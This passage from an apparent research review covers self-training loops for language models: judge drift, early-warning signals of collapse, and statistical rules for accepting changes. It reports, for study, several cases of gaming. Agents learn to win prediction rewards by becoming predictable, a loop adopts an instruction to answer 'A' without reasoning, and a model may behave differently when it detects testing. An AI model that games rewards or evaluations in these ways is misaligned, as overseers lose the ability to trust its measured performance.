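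Fiedler compared scores from a judge model, Mistral Large, against true answers. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge scored it 12.7 points lower. The J factor was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, meaning the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Correcting both scores with a single shared set of error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points below Qwen.

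Successive rounds of one model resemble each other more than Gemma resembles Qwen, so a judge's errors should vary less between rounds than between those two models. But a loop that rewards a judge's approval can shift the errors of even a frozen judge. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Zhou's self-approval experiment, the frozen judge accepted 44% of the wrong answers written before training and 93% of those written after one round.

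If the judge changes as well, even a frozen control's answers can get different scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 and kept the prompts and score threshold. The top 30% of proposals changed by 59%, and the new version gave 93% of all proposals the same score. Changing the judge's instructions can also change the scores. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses both kinds of change to test methods for telling a drifting judge from a drifting system. In a self-rewarding loop, the judge changes every round by design. The simplest check is to store the starting model's answers and have each new judge score them again. Because the answers are fixed, any change in their scores beyond the judge's usual inconsistency comes from the judge.

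Rescoring old answers doesn't help if the judge can't detect the drift. A judge that can't distinguish real references from invented ones will approve both equally often, so its J factor for that fault is zero. The model could start inventing all its references without changing its score. Kaplan acknowledges this limit and adds that a model that detects it is being tested and behaves differently can go undetected by any judge.

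To find out whether a judge's errors have shifted, the developer needs trustworthy labels for answers from both rounds. Crayton calculates that detecting a 10-point difference between false-positive rates of around 20% to 30% takes 292 true negatives on each side. For a judge of correctness, the true negatives are wrong answers, so if a fifth of the answers are wrong, the developer would need to label about 1,460 from each model. Detecting a shift as large as the one from 44% to 93% would take fewer than 20 wrong answers from each model.

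## Which signals warn before accuracy falls

If repeated training on its own outputs is damaging a model, its accuracy on held-out problems will eventually fall. A separate warning signal is useful if it appears earlier or costs less to measure, and if it doesn't appear when the training is doing no damage. Researchers have proposed many such signals, but few have been tested for timing, cost and false alarms together.

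### How to judge an alarm

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, show how easy it is to mistake detecting a failure for predicting it when evaluating a signal. They studied single responses, not training loops, and the failure was a response that repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. A rule based only on length ranks these stuck responses above healthy ones about 99.9% of the time. But it flags the failure only at the last token, typically thousands of tokens after the repetition began, so it never gives early warning.

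The procedure sets each alarm's threshold in advance so that at most 5% of healthy responses trigger it, then counts how many first alarms come before the repetition starts and compares this with alarms that go off at random. A rule based on the model's entropy did worse than chance. On the Apertus model, 11% of its first alarms came in time, compared with 25% of the random ones, probably because a model only becomes confident once it is copying an earlier cycle. A simple classifier trained on Apertus's activations reached 66%. On another model, Mistral, even the classifier's alarms mostly came too late.

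Applying this procedure to training loops would take many healthy loops. In *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control*, Mullett (2026) accepted a detector only if it raised false alarms in 3% to 7% of healthy cases, because a detector can seem sensitive simply by going off often. None of the detectors passed on stock-market data or simulated film recommendations, and Mullett's own never went off at its planned setting. With 38 healthy market periods, a detector had to raise exactly two false alarms to fall within the range. Mullett did not run this test on language models, and studies of self-training rarely include even a dozen healthy loops.

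An alarm's lead time depends on which round is counted as the start of the fall in accuracy. If accuracy peaks in round 4 and visibly declines in round 9, an alarm in round 3 has a lead of one round measured from the peak, or six measured from the visible decline.

The usefulness of an early warning depends on the repair available. Zhang took models saved at different rounds of a collapsing training loop on children's stories and briefly retrained each on data that included 0.5% real text. Perplexity ended at 57 for the round-4 model, 92 for round 6 and 124 for round 8. A longer repair with 10% real text brought them all to 37–41, so repairing later mattered much less.

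### A signal from successive rounds of data

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* contains the most thorough test of a warning signal for self-training. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics for fifteen rounds and evaluated it on 500 held-out problems, with eight answers to each.

| Round | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Distinct correct solution paths per problem |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 41.58% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
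| 3 | 42.30% | 74.6% | 2.74 |
| 4 | 42.99% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.28% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.93% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

The text describes this run as R-Zero, the self-play method, but the tables list the same figures under a simpler loop, which the team built and which graded answers against the correct ones. In the tables, R-Zero declined more gently, from a peak of 48.74% in round 9 to 44.32% in round 15.

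Wang and colleagues first looked at four existing signals: the variance of the rewards, the entropy of the model's predictions, the share of distinct n-grams (short word sequences) in its outputs, and a score for how little the outputs overlap. All four fluctuated throughout the run and gave no clear warning. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the team set a threshold for their own signal but judged these four from a plot, without thresholds. The number of distinct correct paths did fall in round 4, while accuracy was still rising, but the number fell by only 3%.

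Their signal, which they call learnable information gain, uses only the training data. After each round, they fine-tune a small model, Pythia-160M, on that round's questions and answers. They then measure its loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on the next round's data and on the data it was fitted to. The signal for round t is the difference:

C_t = loss on round t − loss on round t − 1

If the new data have the same distribution as the old, C_t is zero. To see what it measures otherwise, suppose the small model matches the old distribution p_(t−1) exactly. Its expected loss on data from a distribution p is then H(p) + KL(p ‖ p_(t−1)). The entropy H(p) is the loss that even a perfect model of p would have, and the KL divergence is the extra loss from using the wrong model. On the old data the divergence is zero, so subtracting gives

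C_t = KL(p_t ‖ p_(t−1)) + H(p_t) − H(p_(t−1))

These terms can cancel. In the earlier example, a model's two ways to open an answer go from a 50–50 split to 90–10. The divergence and the fall in entropy are both 0.53 bits, so C_t is exactly zero despite the drastic change. If the split moves from 70–30 to 90–10, C_t is −0.24 bits. A value near or below zero therefore means that the old model predicts the new data, on average, about as well as its own data, or better, but the data may still be changing.

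Wang and colleagues acknowledge that falling entropy can make the signal negative. This helps the alarm catch harmful narrowing, but a real improvement can also set it off. In the earlier example of a question with four correct answers and 64 wrong ones, accuracy rises from 50% to 90% with no loss of variety among the correct answers. The average loss under the old model falls from 5 bits per answer to 3.4, so C_t is −1.6 bits and the alarm goes off. New questions in each round can raise the signal again, which makes it hard to compare loops that generate their own questions with loops that reuse a fixed set.

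### Six loops that all declined

The alarm goes off when C_t falls below a tenth of its first-round value, and training stops when C_t stays there for two consecutive rounds. Wang and colleagues applied this rule retrospectively to fifteen-round runs of six self-training methods. They compared it with an ordinary check that stops when held-out accuracy has not improved for two rounds and then returns to the best model. The table shows accuracy, with the round of the chosen model in brackets.

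| Method | Best model in hindsight | Stopped by held-out accuracy | Stopped by the signal | No stopping, after round 15 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain loop | 42.99 (4) | 42.99 (4) | 42.99 (4) | 28.93 |
| STaR | 45.43 (9) | 45.18 (8) | 44.87 (6) | 36.37 |
| SPIN | 47.55 (7) | 47.55 (7) | 46.61 (6) | 37.41 |
| AZR | 48.27 (9) | 48.11 (8) | 47.22 (7) | 41.58 |
| R-Zero | 48.74 (9) | 48.62 (10) | 47.86 (8) | 44.32 |
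| R-Diverse | 49.91 (8) | 49.58 (9) | 48.36 (7) | 45.47 |
| Average | 47.15 | 47.01 | 46.32 | 39.01 |

In all six methods, the signal first raised an alarm one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Using it to decide when to stop gave an average accuracy within 0.83 points of the best possible choice and over 7 points better than training to the end. The held-out check came closer, within 0.14 points, but it needs labelled problems and has to train for two rounds past the model it chooses. That takes about 9.7 rounds in all, while the signal stops training after 6.3 on average without using labels. Computing the signal added 2.2% overhead to each round for an 8-billion-parameter model.

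For the plain loop, Wang and colleagues date the start of the decline to round 9, six rounds after the alarm. But their measurements show a clear loss by round 8, when pass@1 was 4.7 points below its peak and pass@8 was 6.8 points below. The alarm therefore came at most five rounds before the loss was visible, and perhaps fewer, because the detailed measurements skip rounds 5 to 7.

A bigger problem is that all six loops declined, so the experiment could not measure false alarms in healthy loops. An alarm that always went off in round 3, regardless of the data, would also have preceded all six peaks, by one to six rounds. A proper test would include loops that keep improving or level off harmlessly, such as the twenty-round loop of Sick and colleagues. A false alarm does little harm in a loop that has levelled off, but more in one that is still improving, because stopping it gives up later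 gains. Even in these six runs, R-Diverse lost 1.55 points by stopping early.

The timing was otherwise fairly robust. With Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and with Qwen3-4B on programming, the alarm again came one round before the peak. When the team resampled each round at a quarter of its size, 78% of trials stopped in the same round as before, and the rest stopped within two rounds of it. But the alarm came two rounds after the peak when a loop switched from mathematics to programming while the small model stayed fitted to mathematics. Refitting the small model on the first programming round restored the one-round lead.

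### Entropy as an alarm

Variety tends to fall first in loops that train on unselected text, so entropy is an obvious thing to watch. Zhang ran five such loops on children's stories and set an alarm for when the entropy of the model's predictions on fixed texts fell to less than half its starting value. The alarm went off before the visible collapse in all five, by a median of two rounds. However, Zhang dated the visible collapse from the round in which perplexity passed five times its lowest value so far and never came back down, and most developers would have intervened well before then.

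The same threshold does badly on Zhang's two GPT-2 loops. In the loop that collapsed, entropy did not fall below half until round 4, when perplexity had already doubled. In the loop with 10% real text, entropy fell below half in round 2, but the loop never collapsed. A much simpler alarm, triggered when perplexity rises 50% above its lowest value, would have gone off in round 4 of the first loop and never in the second. Such a rule is easy to find afterwards with only two runs, but any new signal should have to perform better than a rule this simple.

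Zhang also built a controller that trains on less self-generated text when the entropy signal worsens. It prevented collapse on the children's stories, with a final perplexity of 11.9 (lower is better). But shuffling the controller's settings at random gave 11.6, and using a constant share of self-generated text with the same average gave 10.9. The benefit seems to have come from using less self-generated text, and the timing of the warnings added nothing measurable.

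### Signals during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, developers can also watch how much rewards vary. If an answer gets a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the variance is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.09 when p is 10% or 90%, so low variance can mean that the model almost always solves a problem or that it almost always fails.

The evidence conflicts on whether reward variation falls before performance does. *RAGEN* (2025) reports that in a simple gambling task, the standard deviation of rewards reached its lowest point around step 70, before average reward peaked at step 120. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the two fell together near step 10. Its successor, *RAGEN-2* (2026), found that reward variance had a correlation of 0.63 with task success but only −0.14 with entropy, so monitoring either reward variance or entropy doesn't replace monitoring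 the other. Checking the format of the answers didn't help either, because the format stayed almost perfect in runs whose reasoning had turned into templates.

R-Zero keeps only questions on which 30% to 70% of the Solver's answers agree, which limits what reward variance can reveal. On those answers, the variance must stay between 0.21 and 0.25, even if more and more of the agreed answers are wrong.

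Logs of what an agent does may give earlier warning than its rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose number of search-and-read steps per task spiked about fifteen training steps before its reward fell. The paper suggests an alarm at 1.5 times the usual number, a rule of thumb from particular runs.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) comes closer to a proper test of an alarm. In its experiments, agents also earned rewards for their predictions, and some learned to collect these rewards by becoming predictable. The alarm required three signs at once: falling entropy, a prediction score of at least 0.95, and episodes at least 95% as long as the limit. The thresholds came from four collapsed runs. On three other runs that collapsed in the same way, the alarm came 73, 53 and 13 training steps early, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. These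 results are encouraging, but one false alarm in eleven is compatible with a true rate as high as 36%, at 95% confidence. Two of the three signs are also specific to this kind of agent.

Reward is a useful baseline for these signals. Lin found that stopping after three consecutive declines in score would have kept accuracy at 34% to 35%, compared with 38% to 48% for the best choices in hindsight. A more elaborate alarm could improve accuracy by at most that difference, which noise in Lin's scores probably exaggerates.

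### How much space the answers fill

Entropy usually describes a model's next token. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, track how varied whole answers are in meaning. The model answers the same prompts in every round, and a frozen encoder turns each answer into a list of 384 numbers, v. Adding up these lists in the form

G = Σ v vᵀ

gives a matrix whose 384 eigenvalues measure how far the answers extend in 384 perpendicular directions. The signal is the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues, corrected for the number of answers. Mathematically, this sum is the logarithm of the matrix's determinant.

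The logarithm makes the signal sensitive to the loss of spread in a single direction. For two directions with eigenvalues of 4 and 1, the logarithms sum to 1.39. If the smaller eigenvalue shrinks to 0.01, the total spread falls by only a fifth, but the signal drops to −3.22.

Gu and colleagues tested this on one small model, OPT-125M, using technical documentation. They ran fifty rounds with no real text in the training data. One loop restarted from the original model every round, while the other continued from the latest model. The table shows how much the signal changed from the start.

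| Round | Restarted from the original model | Continued from the latest model |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | −139 | −127 |
| 7 | −145 | −277 |
| 11 | −172 | −656 |
| 16 | −169 | −266 |
| 35 | −159 | −305 |
| 42 | −152 | −2,192 |
| 50 | −151 | −1,537 |

If the loss were spread evenly over the 384 directions, a change of −139 would leave each eigenvalue at about 70% of its original size, and a change of −1,537 would leave it at about 2%. Through round 6, the signal could not reliably separate the mild case from the severe one. From round 7 on, a threshold of −200 would have separated them in every round, but choosing that threshold would have required seeing both runs first.

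The continued loop also appeared to recover twice, around rounds 16 and 35. Gu and colleagues measured neither perplexity nor accuracy, so their experiment can't show whether the model really improved or whether the signal comes before a loss of accuracy. Gupte and colleagues' sparse-autoencoder measurements, which track changes inside the model, are also untested as an early warning.

The share of distinct two-word sequences separated the two loops less clearly than the spectral signal did. It fell from 0.73 to 0.33 in the restarted loop and from 0.72 to 0.25 in the continued one, while the spectral signal differed tenfold between the loops by the end. A measure of how often the same phrases recur separated the loops better than this share did, but it rose later than the spectral signal.

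Gu and colleagues also derived a more cautious version of the signal that allows for answers nobody has examined. It missed the severe case, rising above +1,900 before ending at −2.4. By round 50 of the restarted loop, the main signal had fallen more on creative prompts (by 232) than on neutral ones (by 69), although the results for these smaller groups were noisy.

### How surprising the training data are

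A developer can also examine a batch of data before training on it. In *Learning by Surprise* (2026), Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues define a document's surprise as its perplexity under the current model. They ran ten-round training loops with four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles, news stories and scientific abstracts, and repeated each run three times. They also trained a control on human text.

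Researchers tracked narrowing with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, which they applied to each model's probabilities for the 100 most likely next tokens. They also counted the prompts on which one token received more than 99% of the probability. Both measures rose when the models trained on their own text. After ten rounds of training on text from all three sources, Llama-2-7B had also lost about 23% of its initial accuracy at choosing sensible endings to short passages, a much larger loss than in the control model trained on human text.

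They then tested whether surprise helps explain the narrowing. They sorted 10,000 human documents into ten groups by surprise, did the same with 10,000 generated ones, and trained a fresh copy of the model on each group. In both sets, less surprising documents led to more concentrated predictions. In principle, a developer could therefore anticipate the damage by checking whether surprise drops in the next batch.

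Gambetta and colleagues used surprise to select training data, though, and did not test it as a warning signal. In each round, they trained on the 1,000 most surprising documents from a pool of human and generated text. This kept predictions less concentrated than training on randomly chosen human text did. But at least 97% of the selected documents were human-written, so the result is weak evidence about loops with no human text in the pool.

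Surprise would probably produce some of the same false alarms as entropy. If a model samples text at temperature 1.0 and keeps all of it, the text's average log perplexity is essentially the model's entropy per token, so it falls during successful sharpening as well as during collapse.

### What each signal caught and missed

None of these signals has a well-measured false-alarm rate in repeated self-training, so for now an alarm justifies grading more of the model's outputs but not rejecting a round. Sequential tests can limit the extra false alarms that come from checking every round.

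| Signal | What it needs | What it caught | What it missed or left untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | labelled problems | the best round, or one close to it, in six declining loops | needs extra rounds to confirm a peak and can miss a loss of variety |
| Learnable information gain | data from two rounds and a small model | six declines, one to four rounds before the peak | late after a change of task; no test on healthy loops |
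| Entropy on fixed texts | the model's probabilities | five collapses, two rounds early by a late definition of collapse | false alarm in one GPT-2 loop and no lead over perplexity in the other |
| Reward variance | rewards for several answers per prompt | an approaching peak in one agent task | no lead in Sokoban; no warning in the fifteen-round mathematics run |
| Distinct n-grams | generated text | heavy repetition after fifty rounds | no warning in the mathematics run; weak separation of mild and severe narrowing |
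| Steps per task | logs of an agent's actions | a fall in reward, about fifteen training steps early | no reported false-alarm rate |
| Three combined signs in agents | entropy, prediction scores and episode lengths | three collapses, 13 to 73 training steps early | too few healthy runs to pin down the false-alarm rate |
| Spectral measure | answers to fixed prompts and a frozen encoder | severe narrowing from round 7 | no reliable separation through round 6; no comparison with accuracy |
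| Surprise of the training data | the current model and the next batch | documents that make predictions narrower | no test of lead time or false alarms |

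## Tests of rules for accepting, stopping and rolling back

At the end of each round, the developer has to decide whether to replace the current version with the new one. Most automated loops run both versions on the same tasks and keep the new one if it scores higher. These tasks are called the selection set.

In 2026 several researchers tested this keep-if-better rule against stricter ones. In four of the five studies below, the loop edited prompts or other written instructions, and in the fifth it edited small machine-learning programs. Such loops take little enough compute to run many times, which makes the results more reliable. But none of them changed a language model's weights, so it isn't clear how much of the results applies to self-training.

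### Why keep-if-better goes wrong

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways the rule accepts changes that don't help. Two of them would exist even with fresh tasks every round. If a loop tries several candidates per round and keeps the best, a lucky candidate tends to win. If it runs for many rounds, the small chances of error add up.

The third problem comes from reusing the selection set. Suppose a model sorts questions by topic, and three of the 16 selection tasks are about rivers. A rewritten prompt that adds a rule about rivers could gain 19 points on the selection set, even if rivers make up only 1% of ordinary questions. The loop keeps the rule and builds on it, so later candidates are increasingly fitted to these 16 tasks. Ordinary significance tests are valid only when the test tasks were not used to choose the candidate, so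 their stated error rates no longer hold.

### The winner's curse

The scores of accepted changes overstate their benefit, an effect known as the winner's curse. Suppose a change makes the model worse by exactly one standard error, e. Its measured effect is −e + eZ, where Z is a random draw from the standard normal distribution. The rule accepts the change if Z is above 1, which happens 16% of the time. In those cases the average of Z is

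φ(1) / (1 − Φ(1)) = 0.242 / 0.159 ≈ 1.53

where φ is the height of the bell curve and Φ the area to the left. The accepted cases therefore overstate the effect by 1.53 standard errors on average. The log shows a gain of about half a standard error, and the model has lost a whole one.

With 16 tasks and a variance of 0.1 in the task-by-task differences, the standard error is 7.9 points. If a change that lowers the true score by 7.9 points is accepted, it seems on average to add 4.2 points. With 256 tasks, the standard error is 2 points, and the same change would be accepted about once in 30,000 tries.

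Choosing among candidates adds to the problem. If equally good candidates have independent errors, the best score is too high by an average of 1.03 standard errors with four candidates and 1.77 with 16.

### How far loops overstate their progress

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the effect in loops where Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each of 20 steps, the model wrote four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. The tasks came from TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (matching customers' messages to 77 requests) and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics). Hu and Tang measured held-out accuracy on another 600 tasks that the loop never used. They planned the main study in writing before running it, and each figure from that study averages eight runs.

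| Model and tasks | Final selection score minus held-out accuracy, 16 / 256 selection tasks | Real gain on held-out tasks, 16 / 256 selection tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 / 1.4 points | 13.7 / 24.2 points |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 / 1.3 | 14.0 / 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 / 2.7 | −0.6 / −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 / 4.9 | 1.5 / 3.1 |

The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection tasks and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On TREC, the larger set also led to better instructions, but required 16 times as much evaluation. On the other tasks, it mainly made the logged scores more accurate.

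A loop that starts from a good version has little left to gain, so the gains in its log are mostly noise. Hu and Tang started GEPA, a program that improves prompts automatically, from a strong prompt and gave it 16 validation tasks. The reported gains were 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

Hu and Tang removed the average bias with a small audit. They scored the starting and current instructions on 64 tasks not used for selection, which took a tenth as many evaluations as the loop itself. When loops used 16 tasks for selection, their reported gains were 10.8 points too high on average, while the audit's estimates had no average bias. But a single audit was typically off by 5.7 points, almost as much as the average real gain of 6.2. Sixty-four tasks are therefore enough to show that reported gains are too high across a group of loops, but too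 few to show whether one particular loop has improved.

### Stricter tests for each change

The obvious remedy is to demand more evidence before accepting a change. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) uses a betting test like that of Richter and colleagues, again starting with a wealth of 1 and accepting the new version once the wealth reaches 20. The test counts only tasks where one version succeeds and the other fails. It multiplies the wealth by 1.5 when the new version wins and by 0.5 when it loses, so seven straight wins bring the wealth to 17.1 and an eighth brings it to 25.6. If the new version is no better and is tested on fresh tasks, the chance of accepting it is at most 5%.

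The 5% applies to each candidate, so a loop that tries 100 useless changes may still accept five. The proof also doesn't cover candidates that the loop designed using results from the same tasks.

Shawn tried PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that edited their prompts for grade-school mathematics, using 40 selection problems. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a large and known improvement. Keep-if-better accepted three or more changes per run, of which 30% to 42% brought no gain on separate audit problems. PACE accepted only the removal. In another, no large gain was available and the models answered with random sampling. Keep-if-better accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, most of them useless, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run.

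These experiments favour strict rules, because they offered either one huge real improvement or none. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did about as well as PACE. When Shawn reduced the planted improvement to about 18 points, PACE captured 14 of them and keep-if-better captured all 18.

Hu and Tang got a less encouraging result when real improvements came in several steps. They compared keep-if-better with three alternatives over whole runs:

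- McNemar's test at the 5% level.
- Select-then-confirm, which picks the best candidate on half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half.
- A calibrated rule, which uses an earlier pilot run to estimate how often changes help and discounts the measured gain accordingly.

With 16 selection tasks, none of these rules beat keep-if-better overall. The calibrated rule finished 2.1 points lower on average (95% interval from 4.3 lower to 0.1 higher) and select-then-confirm 1.6 points lower, which may be due to chance. McNemar's test lowered the TREC results by 7.4 and 12.3 points, because 16 tasks are usually too few to show a significant difference at the level the test requires.

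Yet the calibrated rule did help with single decisions on fresh tasks. On average, a keep-if-better decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, while a decision under the calibrated rule raised it by 0.28. The calibrated rule did better mostly by accepting changes less often, in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. More than half of the changes it accepted were still harmful.

Hu and Tang suggest that reusing tasks makes the keep-if-better rule stricter than it looks. Suppose the current version scores 10 points too high because it happens to suit the selection set. A new candidate without this luck has to be more than 10 points better to win. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It protects the loop from many harmful changes but may also block some good ones. Their data fit this explanation but don't prove it. Drawing new selection tasks at every step removes the current version's advantage. In a small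 side experiment with three runs per condition, this doubled the number of accepted changes and reduced the final gain from 21.3 to 14.4 points.

### Limiting what the loop learns from each test

Reused test data was already a problem before language models were trained on their own outputs. Competitors in machine-learning contests can submit many entries and use the public ranking to fit the hidden test set. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a ranking that announces a new score only when an entry clearly beats the competitor's previous best. Competitors then don't see small chance improvements, so they can't use them to fit the test set.

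*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) introduced a related method, the reusable holdout. When an analyst asks for a score, the algorithm compares its values on the training data and on the holdout. If they are close, it returns the training value, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout value with random noise added and counts the query toward a fixed limit. It stops answering once the limit is reached. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses this method can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size. That paper proposes releasing only yes-or-no answers.

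Sun and colleagues apply the same idea to self-improvement in a method called REUSE. The loop learns which candidate was accepted, if any, but never sees the scores or the failed tasks. The selection set can then influence later candidates only through the list of past decisions, and it is possible to count every list that could have occurred. If the loop has accepted p changes before round t, with K candidates per round, there are C(t − 1, p) × K^p possible lists, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p rounds. REUSE divides its total error allowance α among all the comparisons that could arise. Each one gets

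δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)]

With α = 0.05 and eight candidates per round, the error probability δ allowed for a comparison is 0.0016 in the first round and about two in a billion in the tenth, after two accepted changes. The required improvement grows much more slowly than δ shrinks. It is roughly √(2d ln(2/δ)/n), where n is the number of tasks and d is the share of tasks on which the two versions differ. With 2,000 tasks and d = 0.1, it rises from 2.7 percentage points in the first round to 4.5 in the tenth.

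Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on programs that classify forest types from map data. A Qwen model proposed up to eight changes per round for 200 rounds, and the researchers checked every accepted change on 50,000 examples from outside the loop. The table covers 30 runs per method with 2,000 selection examples. A false acceptance is an accepted change that did not improve results on the outside examples.

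| Rule | Accepted per run | False acceptances in all runs | Real improvement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep the best scorer | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| Population search | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 |
| Paired test at 5% each | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Paired test, allowance split evenly | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

The share of false acceptances was 20.7% with population search and zero with REUSE. REUSE also made no false acceptances with 10,000 selection examples. It did far better than the evenly split test, probably in part because it gives a first-round comparison fifty times the allowance, when large gains are still available.

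But keeping the best scorer produced the same real improvement as REUSE, so its 75 false acceptances did little lasting harm. Chen and colleagues' audit of self-improvement research cites studies of image recognition and Kaggle contests that also found less damage from reused test sets than worst-case theory predicts.

However, a stricter rule doesn't necessarily make a loop's own scores trustworthy. In Hu and Tang's runs with 16 selection tasks, the final score was still 10 to 22 points too high under the calibrated rule and select-then-confirm. They recommend reporting a held-out score, with its standard error, alongside the score used for selection.

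### Accepting changes after the gains have stopped

In one run in *Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026), a loop passed every test and still ended up almost where it began. The loop repairs the prompt of a model that answers questions about long chat histories. It develops each repair on 50 questions and accepts it if accuracy doesn't fall on 100 other questions, which stay the same throughout a run.

Four of the five runs ended 5 to 10 points above their starting accuracy. The fifth ended only 1 point above it after six accepted changes, five of them to the prompt. The measured effects of those five were +1, +7, +9, 0 and +1 points. The last one made seven wrong answers right and six right answers wrong. If a changed answer is equally likely to become right or wrong, the standard error for 13 changed answers is 3.6 points, so a 1-point gain is not evidence of improvement. A rule that accepts any change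 that doesn't lower measured accuracy will accept a useless change about half the time.

The 9-point peak probably overstates the loss, since it is the highest of several noisy measurements. Nakajima's account of the baseline for each figure is also hard to reconcile with the final accuracy. Another run accepted four changes without a decline, so the number of acceptances wasn't the problem.

Nakajima proposes requiring a gain of at least 2 points and stopping when successive changes no longer bring gains larger than the noise. This rule should have stopped the weak run after its third prompt change, but Nakajima designed it after seeing that run and hasn't tested it on other runs.

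### When to stop and which version to return

A rule for single changes can't tell the developer when to end the loop. Yin, Liu and Qi (2026), in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, test whether further rounds are still worthwhile. The developer first chooses the smallest average gain that would justify another round, ε. For each task, X is 1 for a new success, −1 for a new failure and 0 for no change. The test bets that the average gain has dropped below ε, and multiplies its wealth by

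1 + λ(ε − X)

for every task, where λ is the stake. Rejected candidates count too, because they also show whether the loop still produces good proposals.

Take ε = 0.01, a stake of 0.4, and a round with 100 tasks, of which 3 improve, 5 get worse and 92 stay the same. Each unchanged task multiplies the wealth by 1.004, each improvement by 0.604 and each loss by 1.404. Together they give

1.004^92 × 0.604^3 × 1.404^5 ≈ 1.74

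The alarm threshold is 1/δ, or 20 for the usual δ = 0.05. The wealth reaches about 16 after five such rounds and about 27 after six, so the alarm comes in the sixth round.

A single bet would react too slowly after a good start. If the first round improves 20 tasks and worsens 2, the wealth falls to about 0.0001, and it would take 22 stalled rounds to reach the threshold. Yin and colleagues therefore start a new bet in every round and track the one with the most wealth. In this example, the bet that starts in round 2 triggers the alarm in round 7. The round in which the wealthiest bet started is also the estimate of when progress ended, so the developer goes back to the version from the round before, here round 1. Lin's early stopping instead goes back to the checkpoint with the best score, which makes the choice subject to the winner's curse.

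On SearchQA, a set of trivia-style questions, the test ended a 40-round loop at round 4 and returned the version from round 1. That version scored 82.43% on 1,400 new questions, compared with 82.00% for the version selected by the full run. The 95% interval for the difference is −1.1 to +2.0 points, so the two are about equally good. Stopping early used 92% fewer tokens than the full run.

Other results suggest a small loss. On GSM8K, with the same loop and 200 selection problems, the returned version was 0.8, 1.6 and 1.2 points worse for three models. None of these differences is significant alone, and they are not fully independent because all three models answered the same 500 test problems. Still, three losses of similar size make it likely that the loops could have gained about one more point.

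The test raised no alarm on SpreadsheetBench, where scores kept improving for much of a 16-round run, but that is only one healthy run. The test guarantees only that, if every round remains worthwhile, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ, or 20 rounds, so a 40-round loop could easily trigger one.

In a run on mathematics questions, the loop eventually adopted an instruction to answer "A" without reasoning, because "A" was often correct in that benchmark. The test would have stopped the loop in round 8, before the instruction appeared in round 16. But if the instruction had appeared in round 3, the test would have registered a large improvement and let the loop continue.

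### What reused tasks do to the stopping test

Yin and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the results on different tasks are independent, given everything known before the round. It also concerns the expected gain on the selection set. Both points matter when every round is evaluated on the same tasks.

Answers may not be independent if one change affects many of them. A new instruction about format, for example, might make 30 answers unreadable. The test counts these as 30 separate pieces of evidence that progress has ended, although a single mistake caused them all.

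Reusing the selection set creates a different problem, because the current version's past luck affects every later comparison. Suppose that version scores 5 points too high on the set, and a candidate that doesn't share its luck is really 2 points better. The candidate will appear 3 points worse on average. A few such rounds can set off the alarm while the loop is still producing real improvements. The test is still mathematically valid, because the expected gain on those particular tasks really is negative, but the developer wanted to know about new tasks. Candidates fitted to the selection set can also cause the opposite error, by keeping the alarm from going off after real progress has ended.

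Yin and colleagues rightly compared the returned versions on unseen questions and found no large losses. They didn't measure how often reusing a selection set causes a false alarm. A developer could measure this by running the test on two selection sets at once, one fixed and one that changes every round.

### From prompts to weights

The winner's curse arises in the same way whether a loop changes a prompt or trains a new model. Paired comparisons, betting tests and the reasons for keeping an untouched audit set also apply in both cases. Sun and colleagues explicitly allow a change to include model parameters, though they leave tests on trained language models to future work.

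Self-training usually produces one new model per round, which reduces the effect of luck in choosing among candidates. This advantage disappears if the developer saves ten checkpoints during the round and keeps the one that scores best. REUSE's condition that the loop receives only the decisions is also easy to break. For example, the agent in *Sage-Evolve-Preview* reads failed answers to design the next batch of training data. That is a sensible way to find faults, but the answers have to come from tasks outside the selection set.

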